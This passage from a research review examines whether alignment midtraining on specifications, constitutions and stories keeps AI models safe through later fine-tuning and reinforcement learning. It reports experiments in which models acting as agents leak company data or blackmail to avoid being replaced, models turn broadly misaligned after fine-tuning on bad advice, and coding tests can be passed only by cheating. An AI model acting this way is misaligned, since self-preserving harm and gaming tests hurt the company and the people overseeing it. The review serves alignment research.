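To test whether the effect lasts, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The misalignment rates stayed roughly where post-training had left them, and they found no sign of elasticity. This run was much longer than the one in which Guo and colleagues removed Llama's refusals with a hundred examples.

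However, the rates stayed level in all the models, whatever their pretraining data. Even the ordinary model did not return towards its base rate of 45 per cent. So the test shows that this kind of fine-tuning did little damage, but not that early safety data protects a model from damage. The multiple-choice questions also kept the models practised in the test's format. Moreover, choosing between two written actions is a different skill from refusing a harmful request.

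In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned four of the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and none of the pretraining mixtures consistently protected against this. The trait training of Jagadeesh and colleagues worked much better in a similar test, though in a different model.

### Specifications and constitutions

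Some developers write a document, called a specification or constitution, that describes how their models should behave. Midtraining can teach a model the contents of this document before the model trains on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour.

Li and colleagues, whose cheese example showed how one dataset can fit several values, applied this to AI agents. They wrote a specification about self-preservation. It explains, for instance, how fear of termination can distort judgement, and borrows from Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters on documents discussing it, then fine-tuned them on short conversations that follow it. In the tests, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may soon be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. These are the average rates of harmful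 action:

| Training | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Midtraining also reduced the number of conversations needed. On Qwen2.5, the midtrained model did as well as an ordinary model fine-tuned on about 40 times as much data. This resembles savings in the research on forgetting, except that the first lesson came from documents rather than practice. With enough fine-tuning on written reasoning, though, Qwen3 reached a rate near zero with or without midtraining. Li and colleagues take this as a hint that the benefit may not carry over to large-scale reasoning training, but the test can't reveal any remaining difference when both models score almost perfectly.

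Fine-tuning was the last training stage in these main experiments. The results show that midtraining can make safety training generalise better, but they provide little evidence of how long the improvement lasts.

Kutasov and colleagues did train further, starting from base versions of Claude models and using documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI characters who behave admirably. After a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning, the model's rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories were not about blackmail, and the researchers believe they work by changing what the model expects of AI characters in general. As support, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude, as though its safety training were attached to one character.

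Fiction about kindly AI companions worked much less well for Tice and colleagues than documents about specific high-stakes choices. Their models were smaller, and their stories contained a lot of plot and scenery, while the stories for Claude narrated the character's reasons for its decisions.

To test persistence, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model, one with ordinary fine-tuning and three that had first trained on the constitution documents. They then trained all four with RL in environments that reward harmlessness. The ordinary version improved, but the versions trained on the documents kept their advantage as training went on.

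That is good evidence that the benefits of the two stages add up. It is weaker evidence of durability, because the RL rewarded the same kind of conduct that the documents described and so did not compete with it. Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. That model scored 0 per cent on the tests of harmful action, but Anthropic changed much else in its safety training at the same time.

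### When later examples disagree

Baines and colleagues tested what happens when the later data do compete. In their fictional world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of rules about qualifications and fair turns or by choosing the cheapest crew to maximize profit. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who decide one way or the other. After general instruction tuning, they trained the models on 8,192 example decisions in which both methods led to the same crew. They then tested the models on voyages where the methods led to different crews.

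The model midtrained on the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, and the one midtrained on profit chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. The examples were consistent with either motive, so midtraining determined how each model behaved. But when only 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, showed the opposite motive, these rates fell to 13 and 46 per cent.

The 164 examples can outweigh 190 million tokens because they were the only ones that fit one motive better than the other. The other 8,028 fit both equally well, so they did not protect the charter. As in the weighted sum of Varma and colleagues, strength could move from one motive to the other without worsening the fit. When 10 per cent of the examples favoured one motive and another 10 per cent favoured the other, both midtrained motives still weakened.

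The model that had stopped following the charter could still explain the rules in conversation, and it endorsed them about as often as the model that obeyed them. But it followed the charter less often as doing so became more expensive. Judging by this behaviour, the charter seems to have been displaced but not erased. The natural test would be to measure how quickly a few charter examples restore the old conduct, which the researchers did not do. Asking a model about its principles may therefore not show a developer that they have stopped guiding its actions.

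Midtraining was also only partly effective for rules that no later example demonstrated. Two of the charter's seven deciding rules never came up in the fine-tuning data. GLM-4.5-Air followed them 53 per cent of the time after midtraining on the charter, compared with 19 per cent for a control model. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the rate rose only from 26 to 37 per cent. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced worked examples of these two rules in the documents with general descriptions.

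A second experiment comes closer to ordinary capability training. Midtraining documents described eight unusual rules of an invented programming language, and the later fine-tuning taught the models to write programs using four of them. The models became much better at those four. These figures show how often they used the other four, in problems designed to call for them:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 1,024 examples |
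|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 12B | 48% | 9% |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 60% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 110B | 75% | 50% |

The fine-tuning examples never contradicted the missing rules but didn't use them either, and the models learned to complete tasks without them, often by finding workarounds. Coding conventions are not values, but a safety principle that never comes up in later training could fade in the same way.

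### Repeating the specification experiments

Baines and colleagues also repeated the work of Li and colleagues, with mixed results. In the cheese experiment, documents about American values might make a model more pro-American by themselves, without changing what it learns from the cheese conversations. To isolate the combined effect, the researchers calculated

T(both) − T(fine-tuning only) − T(midtraining only) + T(neither)

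where T is how strongly a model shows the value. Suppose the scores are 75, 45, 60 and 40. The result is 75 − 45 − 60 + 40 = 10, so 10 points appear only when both stages are present. Across six models and two values, the result was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in the other five.

The large reduction in harmful action by agents was easier to reproduce. The released models that had midtraining followed by fine-tuning acted harmfully in about 3 per cent of cases for Qwen2.5 and 11 per cent for Qwen3. The researchers then replaced some of the fine-tuning answers with answers that violated the specification. When they replaced 2 per cent, Qwen2.5 misbehaved in 31 per cent of cases with midtraining and 65 per cent without it. At 20 per cent, the midtrained Qwen2.5 returned to its original rate of 67 per cent. Qwen3 returned to its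 original rate only when 80 per cent of the answers violated the specification.

Midtraining therefore protected against a small amount of bad data here, unlike in the charter experiment. One likely reason is that almost all the remaining answers actively supported the specification, whereas the ambiguous crew assignments had supported both motives.

### The disagreement about reasoning training

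OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports the weakest effects. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, and midtrained two copies on 340 million tokens of the synthetic documents from Tice and colleagues, one on documents about good AI and the other on documents about bad AI. They did not midtrain a third copy. They then trained all three with supervised fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. They left out safety training so that it could not mask or amplify the effect of the documents.

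On the two-option questions, the three models still came out in the expected order after RL, though closer together than in the original work. On seven sets of conversational tests, which covered topics such as deception and compliance with the company's rules, the model trained on good documents and the one trained on bad documents mostly scored alike. Both did at least as well as the model trained on no documents. On tests of agents, including coding tasks that can only be passed by cheating, the three models had about the same average score.

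| Study | Later training | Did it teach safety? | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | Yes, mainly about misuse | A large difference on two-option questions |
| Li and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | Yes, on the same specification | Much less harmful action by agents |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning, then RL | Yes, the RL rewarded harmlessness | The advantage, which lasted through RL |
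| OpenAI | Supervised fine-tuning, then RL on reasoning | No | A small difference on questions, none on average for agents |
| Baines and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning or RL on crew choices | Only in some versions | Anything from 90 to 13 per cent, depending on the examples |

Kutasov and colleagues report an effect that persists through RL, while OpenAI reports one that tends to disappear. The clearest difference in design is that Kutasov and colleagues used RL to teach harmlessness and OpenAI used it to teach reasoning. Both results could be right if midtraining mainly changes how a model interprets later safety examples, as Li and colleagues propose, because it should then have little effect when no such examples follow. Kutasov and colleagues would have tested midtraining as an aid to safety training, and OpenAI would have tested it as a substitute.

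But the two studies also differ in other ways. The Claude documents described the model's own character and reasons, while OpenAI used scenarios about various fictional AIs. The Claude tests centred on blackmail and similar dilemmas. OpenAI also included a blackmail scenario, which was the only conversational test on which the model trained on good documents clearly beat the model trained on bad ones.

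Reasoning training may not have removed anything in OpenAI's models either. In the model trained on good documents, scores for good conduct on the two-option questions stayed level or fell slightly during RL, so the documents' effect there largely persisted. On the conversational and agentic tests, the documents may never have had much effect. Poor generalisation and poor durability look the same in a finished model, but comparing the models on all the tests just before and after RL would distinguish them.

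Baines and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by using the same ambiguous crew assignments for supervised fine-tuning and RL. Working with a Gemma 4 model, they took the weight change produced by midtraining and added it to a finished assistant, a technique they call grafting. Midtraining on the charter raised the share of charter choices by 34 percentage points in models trained with supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points in models trained with RL without written reasoning. The RL models mostly chose profit regardless of their midtraining. Picking the cheapest crew is a much simpler calculation than applying seven rules in order, which may be why the models learned it during RL.

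When the model could reason in writing, midtraining gave it a moderate preference for the charter, and 256 steps of RL then reduced that preference slightly. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and still chose the cheapest crew. So RL can weaken the effect of midtraining even when the reward never opposes it. The size of the reduction depended on the form of RL, and the result comes from one task with few repeated runs.

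A better test of the disagreement would train copies of a single model in four ways. Two copies would get midtraining on a constitution, and all four would then go through the same reasoning RL. Afterwards, one copy with midtraining and one without would get safety training. If midtraining only helps a model learn from safety examples, its benefit should appear mainly when safety training follows. Comparing how many examples these two copies need to reach a given level of safety would also show whether any effect of midtraining remained after the reasoning RL, even if the copies had behaved the same before safety training.

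### Behaviour and mechanisms

Almost all of this evidence concerns behaviour. None of these experiments identifies a mechanism inside the network and follows it through later training, so they don't directly test the proposal that early safety training lasts because it shapes a model's main mechanisms.

The timing experiment, which comes closest, used simple classifiers trained on the models' activations to separate safe from harmful text. The classifiers did this most cleanly in models that had trained on tagged harmful text from the start. But cleaner separation did not lead to safer answers. Under ordinary sampling, the safest model after mathematics training was the one that had started on tagged text 20 per cent of the way through pretraining. Similarly, fine-tuned chat models can recognise a harmful request and still comply.

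The model's written reasoning about the charter is also behaviour, and it may not reflect what determined the choice. Kutasov and colleagues say they lack a full mechanistic explanation for several of their findings, including why documents about the constitution work better than conversations about it.

Researchers could get better evidence by swapping layers between the models released by Tice and colleagues, which share an architecture but differ in their training data about AI, as in the experiment on the small network that stopped learning from its prompts. Grafting offers a more direct test, because midtraining adds a known change to the weights that researchers could subtract after later training. If the safe behaviour disappeared while other skills stayed intact, the model would still be relying on what midtraining had taught it, but if the behaviour remained, later training would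 have made it independent of that change.
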